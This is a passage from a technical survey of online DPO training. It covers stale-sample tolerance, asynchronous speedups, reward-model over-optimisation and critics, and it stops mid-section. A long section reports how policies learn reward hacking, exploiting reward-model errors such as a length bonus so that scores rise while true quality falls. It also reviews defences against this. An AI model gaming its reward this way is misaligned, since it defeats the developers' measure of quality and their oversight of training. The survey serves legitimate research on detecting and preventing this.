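Entropy measures how varied the policy's choices are. As it shrinks, the two responses to a prompt become more alike, and the scorer's ranking depends on trivial differences. If the responses are identical, their gradients cancel and the policy learns nothing from the pair. A higher sampling temperature can restore some variety, but if it is too high, the policy trains on poor text it would rarely produce in normal use.

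Drift is harder to stop because the DPO loss has no separate KL term. A larger $\beta$ makes the update shrink sooner as the two responses' log-ratios move apart. The update is scaled by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio gap. At a gap of 20, this factor is still 0.12 if $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.00005 if $\beta = 0.5$. It never reaches zero, so a developer may also need to end training once the KL divergence passes a set limit. Large drift also raises the risk of over-optimisation.

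### Testing tolerance of stale samples

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how well PPO, RLOO and online DPO learn from stale samples. They used the TL;DR summarisation task, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. After relabelling the preference dataset with the gold model, they trained a smaller reward model on the new labels. They then trained the policy against the smaller model and used the gold model to measure how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

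In the main experiments, both the policy and the smaller reward model were 410-million-parameter Pythia models. Each run consisted of 256 updates with mini-batches of 512, or about 131,000 responses in total. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied staleness by having the policy generate enough responses for $N$ mini-batches at a time, then training on those mini-batches one after another. At $N = 1$, every response comes from the current policy. At $N = 64$, there are only four rounds of generation, and the last update in each round uses responses from a policy that is 63 updates old. This setting is close to the iterative DPO that Hu describes.

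PPO had the highest win rate of the three methods at $N = 1$ and did almost as well at $N = 2$, but its win rate fell steadily as $N$ grew. When win rate is plotted against KL divergence, all of PPO's runs lie on roughly the same curve, so stale samples slowed its progress without changing the trade-off between the two. RLOO also did much worse with stale samples, while online DPO kept most of its performance. At $N = 4$, online DPO had a higher win rate than the others at a lower KL divergence, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount.

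Larger policies lost less performance as $N$ increased. Noukhovitch and colleagues used online DPO to train policies of 410 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, with the reward model fixed at 410 million. The smallest policy's results were far from its best at $N = 16$ and $N = 32$, whereas the largest policy came close to its best even at $N = 64$. A larger reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, but the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate at $N = 64$.

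### Why does the DPO loss tolerate stale samples?

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested whether online DPO's advantage came simply from choosing the better of the two responses it generates per prompt. They fine-tuned a policy on only the higher-scoring response, and this best-of-two method lost much more of its performance as $N$ grew than online DPO did. They suggest that online DPO is robust because its loss contrasts a good response with a bad one.

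Contrast between responses is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the RLOO runs also compared two responses per prompt, and for any pair, RLOO and online DPO differ only in the weight of the update. In a separate test, the performance of a version of RLOO without a correction for staleness fell to zero at $N = 16$.

The weights suggest a further reason. On a stale pair, the policy may already strongly favour the better response, in which case online DPO makes a smaller update. With $\beta = 0.1$, its weight falls from 0.05 at an implicit margin of zero to 0.005 at a margin of 3. Uncorrected RLOO's weight depends only on the rewards, so it does not shrink as the margin grows.

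PPO and the corrected version of RLOO limit such updates using the ratio of each response's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. This can also prevent useful learning. In the corrected RLOO, the ratio covers the whole response, so if every token in a 100-token summary becomes 0.2% more probable, the ratio reaches 1.22. A typical upper limit of 1.2 would prevent the update from raising the summary's probability further. The DPO loss has no such ratio and remains valid for preference pairs from any source. These differences follow from the formulas, but Noukhovitch and colleagues did not test them separately.

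### Speed gains from asynchronous training

Tolerance of stale samples matters because it lets generation and training run at the same time, which is faster. In synchronous training, the training GPUs wait for new responses, and any separate generation GPUs wait for the next update. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' asynchronous version, some GPUs generate responses with the current policy while others train on the previous batch, so each update uses responses that are one step old.

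On TL;DR, asynchronous online DPO matched the synchronous version's results at all three model sizes and was 25% faster at 2.8 billion parameters. Part of that speedup came from vLLM, software that only the asynchronous runs used to generate responses. The larger experiments give a fairer comparison because both versions used vLLM. One trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with human-written ones. The other trained Rho-1B, a small model for mathematics, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

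| Task and method | Synchronous result | Synchronous time | Asynchronous result | Asynchronous time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO | 57.2% | 213 min | 57.2% | 154 min |
| Chatbot, PPO | 53.0% | 507 min | 52.6% | 446 min |
| GSM8K, online DPO | 52.2% | 218 min | 52.6% | 129 min |
| GSM8K, RLOO | 50.0% | 385 min | – | – |
| GSM8K, PPO from another paper | 50.3% | 864 min | – | – |

For the chatbot, the paper's main results list compute times of 230 for synchronous training and 142 for asynchronous, without a unit, while its appendix lists 213 and 154 minutes. Asynchronous training took 38% less time according to the main results and 28% less according to the appendix. The measured step times support the appendix. In the synchronous run, generation took 21 seconds per step and training took 33, which comes to about 209 minutes over 233 steps. Running generation and training at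 the same time should have taken about 128 minutes, but Python's limits on parallel threads and the transfer of new weights slowed both down.

PPO's win rate also barely changed when its samples were one step old, so this kind of asynchronous training did not need Online DPO's greater tolerance for old samples, though that tolerance would matter with a longer delay. Online DPO still took less than half as long as PPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's value network, which takes time to train and leaves less memory for large batches.

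The PPO result on GSM8K is a weak comparison because its time and accuracy come from a paper by Kazemnejad and colleagues, who used different code, different GPUs and about 650,000 responses instead of 516,000. RLOO is a fairer comparison because it ran in the same code with the same number of responses as Online DPO. Online DPO took 43% less time than RLOO, which also has no critic. It saved time by training on only the best and worst of the four responses generated per problem, whereas RLOO trained on all four.

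Sampling four responses per prompt also sped up online DPO on TL;DR. The reward gap between the best and worst responses was about twice the usual gap between two responses, and training was so much faster that Noukhovitch and colleagues halved both the learning rate and the number of steps. The policy reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as in synchronous training, but with a higher KL divergence. Making several updates on each batch raised the win rate for a given number of responses at the two smaller model sizes, but it also increased drift at all three sizes.

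### Other methods that tolerate stale samples

Newer methods have made other losses tolerant too. Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, introduced TBA, which stores responses from many generating GPUs in a shared buffer and trains on a mixture of recent and older ones. Its loss for each response is

$$\left(\log \hat{Z}(x) + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^2,$$

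where $\hat{Z}(x)$ is an estimate of the normalising factor $Z(x)$ from a group of responses to the same prompt. TBA therefore needs no value function. Under the best policy, this loss is zero for every response, regardless of which policy generated it. With two responses, it reduces to the squared-distance version of RPO, up to a constant factor, so TBA is closely related to online DPO but also uses the size of the reward gap.

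On TL;DR with a 410-million-parameter policy, TBA had a win rate of 86%, compared with 85% for online DPO, 86% for PPO and 82% for RLOO. On GSM8K, it averaged 54.6% over three runs of 82 minutes each, while asynchronous online DPO had reached 52.6% in 129 minutes. Bartoldson and colleagues also report that TBA was about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO on TL;DR.

The TBA paper took its online DPO results from Noukhovitch and colleagues instead of rerunning them, and the systems differed in more than the loss. On TL;DR, TBA used three of its four GPUs for generation, while online DPO used one. TBA's shortest runs also trained on only 41,000 responses, less than a third as many as Noukhovitch and colleagues' standard runs. The speed-up therefore can't be attributed to the loss alone. The abstract of the NeurIPS version reports gains over online DPO with models of up to 7 billion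 parameters.

TBA still needs recent samples. On TL;DR, its win rate was 82% when recent responses made up 50% of the training data and 80% when they made up 60%, but it fell to 67% when they made up 40%. Mathematics was more sensitive to this share, and the main GSM8K runs drew 95% of their data from the most recent responses.

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO, which usually use importance weights to correct for training on responses from an older policy. The weight of a response is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Small changes compound over a long response. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the weight is about 145. A few responses with large weights can then dominate an update.

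They measure this with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. Eight responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 8. If one has a weight of 20 and the other seven have weights of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.8. In their experiments, this number collapsed shortly before the KL divergence surged and accuracy dropped.

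Variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO) lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. In the example, the learning rate would drop to about 47% of its usual value. VCPO also calculates a baseline, again without a value function, that gives more weight to the responses with the most influence on the update. In one test, the baseline increased the time per step by 19% and memory use by 14%.

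With samples up to 10 steps old, VCPO scored 71.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and used 31% fewer GPU-hours than synchronous training, which scored 72.0%. VCPO remained stable even at a delay of 128 steps. Most alternatives collapsed at a delay of 12 steps on GSM8K, even though none had a critic. They also trained without a KL penalty, whose role online DPO's reference model partly fills, so their collapse does not show how online DPO would behave in the same tests.

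Online DPO's advantage over PPO and RLOO in Noukhovitch and colleagues' tests still holds, but it is no longer the only method that works well with stale samples. TBA matched or exceeded online DPO's published results, and VCPO has handled longer delays on mathematics problems, though it has not been compared directly with online DPO. Online DPO remains simple because it needs neither importance weights nor a replay buffer. At a delay of one step, even PPO did nearly as well as with fresh samples, so the choice of loss matters most when generation runs many updates behind training.

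## What goes wrong when training depends on a reward model?

The policy learns whatever raises the reward model's score, but past some point a higher score no longer means a better response, so a stable training run can still make the policy worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It affects both online DPO and PPO, because both depend on a reward model and PPO's value function doesn't correct that model's errors. Online DPO uses only the ranking of the two responses, not the size of the score gap, which limits the harm from very large errors. But an error that ranks the worse response higher still trains the policy in the wrong direction.

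### How a frozen reward model fails

The failure builds up in steps:

1. The reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy or another model wrote, and its scores are most accurate on similar text.
2. Training changes what the policy writes, so more of its responses differ from anything in the reward model's data.
3. The reward model makes more errors on these responses, some too high and some too low.
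4. Training raises the probability of overrated responses and lowers that of underrated ones, so the errors do not average out.
5. The next batch contains more responses like the overrated ones. The average score rises while quality stalls or falls, and the frozen reward model never learns of its mistake.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured the second and third steps. They call a response unsupported if it contains a token that the reward model's training data gives no reason to expect at that point. The share of unsupported responses grew during RLHF training. In comparisons between new responses and the initial model's, the reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.91% of supported pairs but only 58.10% of unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%.

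Selection causes trouble even if the reward model is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose each score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$ with a mean of zero, and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

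If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, only 80% of any gain in score is real, but quality still rises whenever the score does. Such noise can explain why gains in quality are smaller than gains in score, but not why quality eventually falls. Quality falls only if the errors grow or change as the policy moves, as they did in Dai and colleagues' measurements.

### The over-optimisation curves

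The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first detailed study of the problem. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

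The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. The PPO curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero at $\log d = a/b$. Whatever the constants, the gain is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, for instance, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 106 and returns to its starting value at about 786.

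Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and four passes over the same data did not substitute for four times as much data. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

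Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain in true quality} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Once $K$ outgrows $\log M$, more drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the useful KL budget therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, from 3,000 to 9 million, say. While data is the limit, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

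Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a simplified model in which the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and policy tilting, which reweights the original policy's responses by their scores. Neither method updates a policy step by step as online DPO does, so the rule is better evidence about how much a reward model can improve a policy than about where an online DPO run should stop.

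### Is online DPO exploited less than PPO?

In this example, answers A and B respond to the same question. A has a true quality of 2.0 and is 40 tokens long, while B has a true quality of 1.2. The reward model has learned to add 0.01 points per token, whatever the content. The table shows the effect of making B longer, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy at its first step. RLOO represents methods that use the score itself, and a negative weight means the update favours the worse answer.

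| Length of B | Score of A | Score of B | RLOO weight towards A | Online DPO weight towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 130 tokens | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 500 tokens | 2.4 | 6.2 | −1.90 | −0.05 |

When the responses are equally long, the length bonus cancels and both methods update in the right direction. At 500 tokens, both update in the wrong direction. RLOO's update is nearly five times as large as its correct one, while online DPO's is no larger than usual because it uses only the ranking. At 130 tokens, the bonus barely reverses the ranking, and online DPO does worse because its wrong update is still full size, while RLOO's is an eighth of its usual size.

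The difference persists if training keeps returning to the 130-token pair. RLOO with a KL penalty stops raising the ratio of B's probability to A's once it reaches about 2.7 times its value under the reference model, whereas online DPO keeps raising it.

The frequency of ranking errors therefore matters more to online DPO than the size of the scoring errors. If the reward model ranks a fraction $q$ of pairs correctly and all pairs count equally, the net push towards better responses is $2q - 1$ times what perfect labels would give. Dai and colleagues' figures would give 52% of the full push for supported pairs and 16% for unsupported pairs. Systematic errors do more damage than this average suggests. For example, if the reward model gives a bonus for length, every pair the bonus reverses favours the longer answer, so those errors add up in one direction, while correct labels reward many different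 qualities.

No experiment here shows whether policies exploit the reward model more under online DPO or PPO. Noukhovitch and colleagues' results are mixed. On slightly stale samples, online DPO summarised better than PPO with less drift, but its chatbot responses grew much longer under different KL settings. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, since best-of-$n$ sampling improved and over-optimised at far smaller divergences than PPO did. A fair test would train policies with both methods against the same reward model, then compare their gold scores both at equal reward-model scores and at their peaks.

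### Over-optimisation and overfitting in offline DPO

Offline DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it can also get worse with more training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' PPO formula also fits offline DPO and related methods when GPT-4 win rates replace gold scores. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model.

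But the cause is different. Offline DPO trains repeatedly on the same labelled pairs, with no human ratings of its new responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the DPO loss does not determine a policy's behaviour outside the responses in its dataset. Two policies can have the same minimal loss even if one produces good text outside the dataset and the other produces nonsense.

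A policy can also overfit the pairs it trains on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that offline DPO did worse after training on a full summarisation dataset than after 100,000 examples. The paper suggests that overfitting to the training prompts may explain this, but does not test it.

Developers can use their logs to distinguish overfitting from over-optimisation. When offline DPO overfits, the loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on held-out pairs with reliable labels. When online DPO over-optimises, the reward model's score keeps rising on fresh responses while a separate scorer's ratings fall. Fresh pairs help with overfitting, but they don't fix over-optimisation if the same faulty reward model labels them.

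### NVIDIA's tests with a learned reward model

The RPO experiments at NVIDIA show how much worse online training can do when its reward model has to be learned from data. In some of Sun and colleagues' online runs, the 340-billion-parameter model that served as the true judge scored the policy's responses directly. In others, a reward model trained on the judge's preference labels scored them. These learned reward models started from the same 8- and 70-billion-parameter checkpoints as the policies.

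The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained policy won against its starting model on held-out chat prompts, according to the 340-billion-parameter judge.

| Method | Source of labels or scores | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | True judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online RPO | True judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online RLOO | True judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online RPO | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
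| Online RLOO | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the true judge, online training beat offline DPO in three of the four comparisons. With a learned reward model, it barely improved on the starting model and did much worse than offline DPO, which used the judge's labels directly. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell. Sun and colleagues also used the judge's ratings on validation prompts to pick the best checkpoint of each run, so the results don't show the full decline. A developer without access to the true judge might stop training at a worse checkpoint.

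Sun and colleagues conclude that fully online training is vulnerable to reward hacking, and that training in a few offline rounds, usually fewer than ten, is much less vulnerable. This is plausible because each online update can shift the next batch towards responses that the reward model overrates, and the reward model then scores those responses highly again. In an offline round, the labels stay fixed, so the policy is not rewarded for new ways of exploiting the reward model until the next round begins.

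Their experiments do not test this conclusion directly. The offline rounds used only labels from the true judge, which by definition a policy cannot exploit. An 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate was 68.0% after one round of offline DPO, 76.1% after two and 83.0% after three, but these results don't show how the same rounds would have gone with the learned reward model. The online runs also used RPO and RLOO with four responses per prompt instead of online DPO. The safest reading is that a naively trained reward model can cancel the benefit of fresh responses, whichever of these losses a developer uses.

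### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Working in rounds also lets developers collect new preference labels and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy using reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels by ranking each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO.

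In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every choice Wolf and colleagues tried.

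Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data or a fixed-size sample, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But pooling means the reward model needs more training each round. The fourth-round model trains on four times as many pairs as the first, so four rounds take ten times as much reward-model training as one.

The policy's starting point mattered just as much. Wolf and colleagues tried three options:

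- restarting every round from the original supervised fine-tuned model
- continuing from the latest policy
- starting from a weighted average of the latest policy's weights and those it began the round with

Restarting the policy each round was the most robust because it discarded any harmful behaviour learned in earlier rounds. A policy that continued from its predecessor over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its outputs had also become less varied, which limited how much later training could improve it. Averaging the weights led to steady gains but could not correct policies that had badly over-optimised.

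The findings about reward-model data should largely carry over to online DPO, because a reward model trained on recent responses gives more accurate rankings as well as scores. The size of the gains and the point of collapse may not carry over, because these runs used PPO, very small models and a KL coefficient of only 0.0001, while online DPO has no separate KL term and uses only which response scored higher, not by how much. The advice to restart is the most interesting to test, because iterative DPO usually continues from the latest policy and often makes it the new reference model as well. When the reference changes, the KL penalty implicit in the DPO loss measures only the drift within the current round, not the total since the first. Sun and colleagues saw steady gains when they continued from the latest policy and updated the reference, but they used a judge that the policy could not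 exploit.

### Does cautious offline training help?

Developers often run offline DPO before online training. A large $\beta$ in the offline stage keeps the policy close to the reference model, but Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that it widened the gap between reward-model scores and true performance during online training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen policy with offline DPO at three values of $\beta$, then trained each version online against three small reward models. They measured true performance as accuracy on GSM8K maths problems, and added up, over the run, every amount by which the reward models' scores grew faster than accuracy, relative to their starting values. The total was 31.1 at $\beta = 0.31$, 43.0 at $\beta = 1$ and 145.8 at $\beta = 2.38$.

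The paper's explanation is that a large $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, leaving few ways to improve except by exploiting errors on which the reward models disagree. Disagreement did rise with $\beta$, but the evidence for the rest is weak. The three policies had nearly identical entropy before online training, about 0.81 to 0.82. Policies with a larger $\beta$ also wrote responses closer to the reward models' training data, where scores should be more reliable. The paper's own derivation gives higher entropy at larger $\beta$, which contradicts its explanation.

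The measure of damage has problems too. It excludes most of each run, when accuracy grew faster than the reward models' scores, which is the opposite of reward hacking. In the low-$\beta$ run, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero. Changing $\beta$ also changed the strength of the KL penalty during online training, so the runs differed in more than their offline stage. Three results would also fall in increasing order by chance one time in six.

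The paper gives developers a reason not to assume that a cautious offline start will prevent reward hacking later. But it gives them little basis for choosing a smaller $\beta$, because its online stage used a policy gradient rather than the DPO loss.

### Defences and what they cost

Some defences need only an extra setting, but others add as much machinery as online DPO saved by dropping the critic. The table uses the earlier budget for 8-billion-parameter models, and $P$ is the number of parameters in one model.

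| Defence | Extra cost during policy training | Simplicity lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a KL limit | Almost none | None |
| Penalise length | Almost none | One more setting |
| Track a held-out scorer | About 4% more generation, plus the scoring | Little |
| Use three reward models | 32 GB and $4P$ operations per response token | Some |
| Retrain the reward model between rounds | None, but each round needs new labels and another training run | Some |
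| Have an LLM judge check every response | At least one LLM call per response | Considerable |
| Retrain the reward model alongside the policy | 112 GB | Most of it |
| Penalise unfamiliar tokens through a value function | 128 GB for a separate critic | All of it |

**Stopping at a KL limit** adds little work because trainers already log an estimate of the divergence. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they caution that this could depend on their settings. Choosing the limit is harder. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes stopping offline training when the square root of the divergence reaches about 5.5, which is a divergence of 30. Wolf and colleagues' first-round policies did not collapse until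 the divergence reached about 200. A developer therefore needs some trusted measure of quality to find the limit for each combination of policy, reward model and method.

**A held-out scorer** can provide that measure. It rates responses to a fixed set of prompts but never labels training pairs, so training doesn't directly reward the policy for exploiting it. With 128 pairs per update, generating 1,000 extra responses every 100 updates adds about 4% to the number of responses. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. The second scorer should be trained on different data or come from a different model family, because one trained on the same labels may make the same errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead looks for outlier responses in the reward model's internal representation. This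 avoids a second scorer but requires a specially trained reward model.

**Length control** targets the most familiar error. *AutoRule* (2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues in which PPO performed about as well with response length as its only reward as with a learned reward model. In the example above, subtracting 0.01 points per token restores every label. Too large a penalty causes the opposite error. At 0.03 points per token, a 130-token answer with a quality of 2.0 would lose to a 40-token answer with a quality of 1.2. ODIN, a reward model that separates length from quality, needs no hand-set penalty but must be built before policy training. Controlling length leaves other errors in place. In offline DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction did not stop over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

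**Ensembles** score each response with several reward models and take the average or the lowest score. Taking the lowest score protects against an error that only some members make, but not against one they all share. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. Ensembles improved more with the larger reward models and came close to the results of pooling all the data. Averaging the models' weights, which leaves only one network to run, worked about as well as an ensemble.

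**Retraining** has the strongest evidence of these defences. Besides Wolf and colleagues' results, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares freezing a reward with updating it throughout training, using a reward that comes from human demonstrations instead of preference pairs. Average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen reward, and updating the reward suppressed this growth. When the reward left length out altogether, updating it made little difference (84.6% against 83.2% or 83.7%, depending on the starting model). Much of the benefit here came from correcting one known error, which a length control could also have addressed.

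Retraining the reward model between rounds keeps policy training simple, because the reward model is frozen while the policy learns. The expense is in collecting new labels from people or another trusted source. Updating the reward model continuously, as the online DPO variant D2PO does, keeps its scores more current. But if the reward model is as large as the policy and all its weights are updated, it takes as much memory as a critic.

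An LLM judge can look for new forms of reward hacking during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a system called Dynalize finds them, updates a list of penalties and has a judge apply the penalties to each response. The reward model still supplies the main score. The paper reports better performance than training on the reward model alone, but a developer has to run the judge throughout training, and the judge can make errors.

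**Penalising unfamiliar tokens** is Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). Their reward model also predicts which tokens its training data would contain. BSPO gives the lowest possible value to any token outside that set and leaves the reward for familiar tokens unchanged. In their experiments, it prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives they tried. BSPO acts through the value function, so online DPO cannot use it without adding a critic. A developer could instead discard pairs in which either response contains unfamiliar tokens. This would need no critic, but Dai and colleagues' results do not show whether it works.

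## What is lost when no value function assigns credit within a response?

Online DPO has no estimate of which part of a response made it better or worse. Its update pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, including any sound reasoning before a mistake. Most of these errors cancel out over many fresh responses, so the main effect is slower learning, and the slowdown grows with the length of the response. A value function can reduce this slowdown only if it is accurate, and PPO's value functions often are not. Since 2025, several groups have built better value functions and reported gains over methods without one, but most of their experiments compare PPO with GRPO, not with online DPO.

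### A ten-step solution that fails at step seven

Suppose a policy solves a maths problem 60% of the time. It writes a ten-step solution whose first six steps are correct but routine, so its chance of success stays at 60%. Step seven contains a sign error from which the policy never recovers. The final answer is wrong, so it earns a reward of 0, and online DPO pairs the solution with a correct one.

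The table shows how strongly each method pushes the steps of the failed solution, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy at its first update. In generalised advantage estimation, $\lambda$ sets how much PPO relies on the final reward instead of the critic's later estimates. The group column assumes the group's average reward is exactly 0.6 and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Values can be meaningfully compared only within a column.

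| Steps | Chance of success afterwards | Accurate critic, $\lambda = 0$ | Accurate critic, $\lambda = 1$ | Group average (RLOO, GRPO) | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 60% | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0% | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.05 |
| 8–10 | 0% | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 0$, an accurate critic puts all the blame on step seven. With $\lambda = 1$, which many recent systems use, only the steps after the error avoid blame. The six sound steps before it still get the full blame of −0.6 here, but they get +0.4 when they lead to a correct answer. They do so 60% of the time, so their average is $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$.

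Online DPO benefits from the same averaging. If it pairs a solution that starts with these six steps with another fresh solution, the first wins 24% of the time, loses 24% of the time, and ties otherwise. The sound steps therefore keep their probability on average, but only over many pairs. Offline DPO benefits less from this averaging because a given solution may appear in its dataset only once.

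If the chosen and rejected solutions begin with the same six steps word for word, the log-probabilities of those steps cancel and the update depends only on the tokens that follow. But two newly sampled solutions rarely match for that long, and a reworded version of the same step cancels only partly because its tokens differ.

### Where credit within a response matters

Assigning credit within a response matters little for the short summaries on which researchers have often tested online DPO. A rater judges such a summary as a whole, and qualities like tone and brevity do not depend on a single token.

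In long reasoning, if a 100-token step ruins a 10,000-token solution, 99% of the tokens that online DPO makes less likely had nothing to do with the failure. Agents have the same problem when one bad command spoils an attempt with dozens of sound ones.

Online DPO has no pair to learn from if a live environment gives feedback on only one attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common. Even if a developer can run several attempts, the attempts may differ greatly in length, and the short ones go stale while the slowest finishes. A method with a value function can train on each attempt as soon as it ends.

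### How accurate are PPO's critics?

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence against critics. It compared the critic's estimates with the policy's actual success rate from the same point in a solution. The critic's estimates were biased, and it ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. The paper also found that most reasoning steps hardly change the probability of success. A method that treats all tokens alike therefore loses little if the alternative is a critic that cannot identify the few steps that matter.

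VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. From the start of each step, the policy finishes the solution $K$ times, and the average reward is used as the value. This estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$ if the true chance of success is $p$. In the ten-step example, four continuations per step would give a standard error of about 0.24 before the mistake, small enough to make a drop of 0.6 fairly visible, but would require 40 extra continuations for one solution.

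Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using VinePPO, which changes only PPO's value estimates. VinePPO beat ordinary PPO, RLOO, GRPO and a variant of DPO, and reached their best results in as little as a third of the time, despite the extra sampling its estimates require. Its advantage over PPO is good evidence that accurate credit assignment helps on such problems and that the critic limited PPO's performance.

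Later measurements are more favourable to critics. Li and colleagues measured how often the critic for their 4-billion-parameter policy scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. After 800 training steps, it did so about 96% of the time when the solutions could come from different problems. When both solutions were for the same problem, their critics did so at most 84% of the time, compared with 58% for always preferring the shorter solution.

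When solutions were cut off after only 256 tokens, the critic could separate eventual successes from failures across problems 96% of the time, largely because its estimates reflected how hard each problem was. Online DPO does not need that information, since the value of the prompt cancels. Among attempts at the same problem, the critic was right only 60% of the time after 1,024 tokens and 84% after 4,096. Some of the early weakness is unavoidable, because attempts that will end differently may not have diverged yet.

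Critics for open-ended chat look weaker. Huang and colleagues used critics from finished PPO runs to choose the better of two responses in held-out preference data. The choices were right 60.6% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 57.6% for Mistral 7B. The test is somewhat harsh, because a PPO critic is trained to evaluate its own policy's responses, and these responses came from other models.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that ordinary critics do not reliably improve with size, and argues that a single pass through a network may be too little computation to judge a partial response. Judging a half-finished proof, for example, can require working out much of the rest. The paper's generative critic writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate. This takes far more compute than a single pass, but its estimates were more accurate, and policies trained with it outperformed those trained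 with ordinary critics or with none.

### Better critics against methods without one

*VAPO*, which trains its critic before PPO starts, also adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each response:

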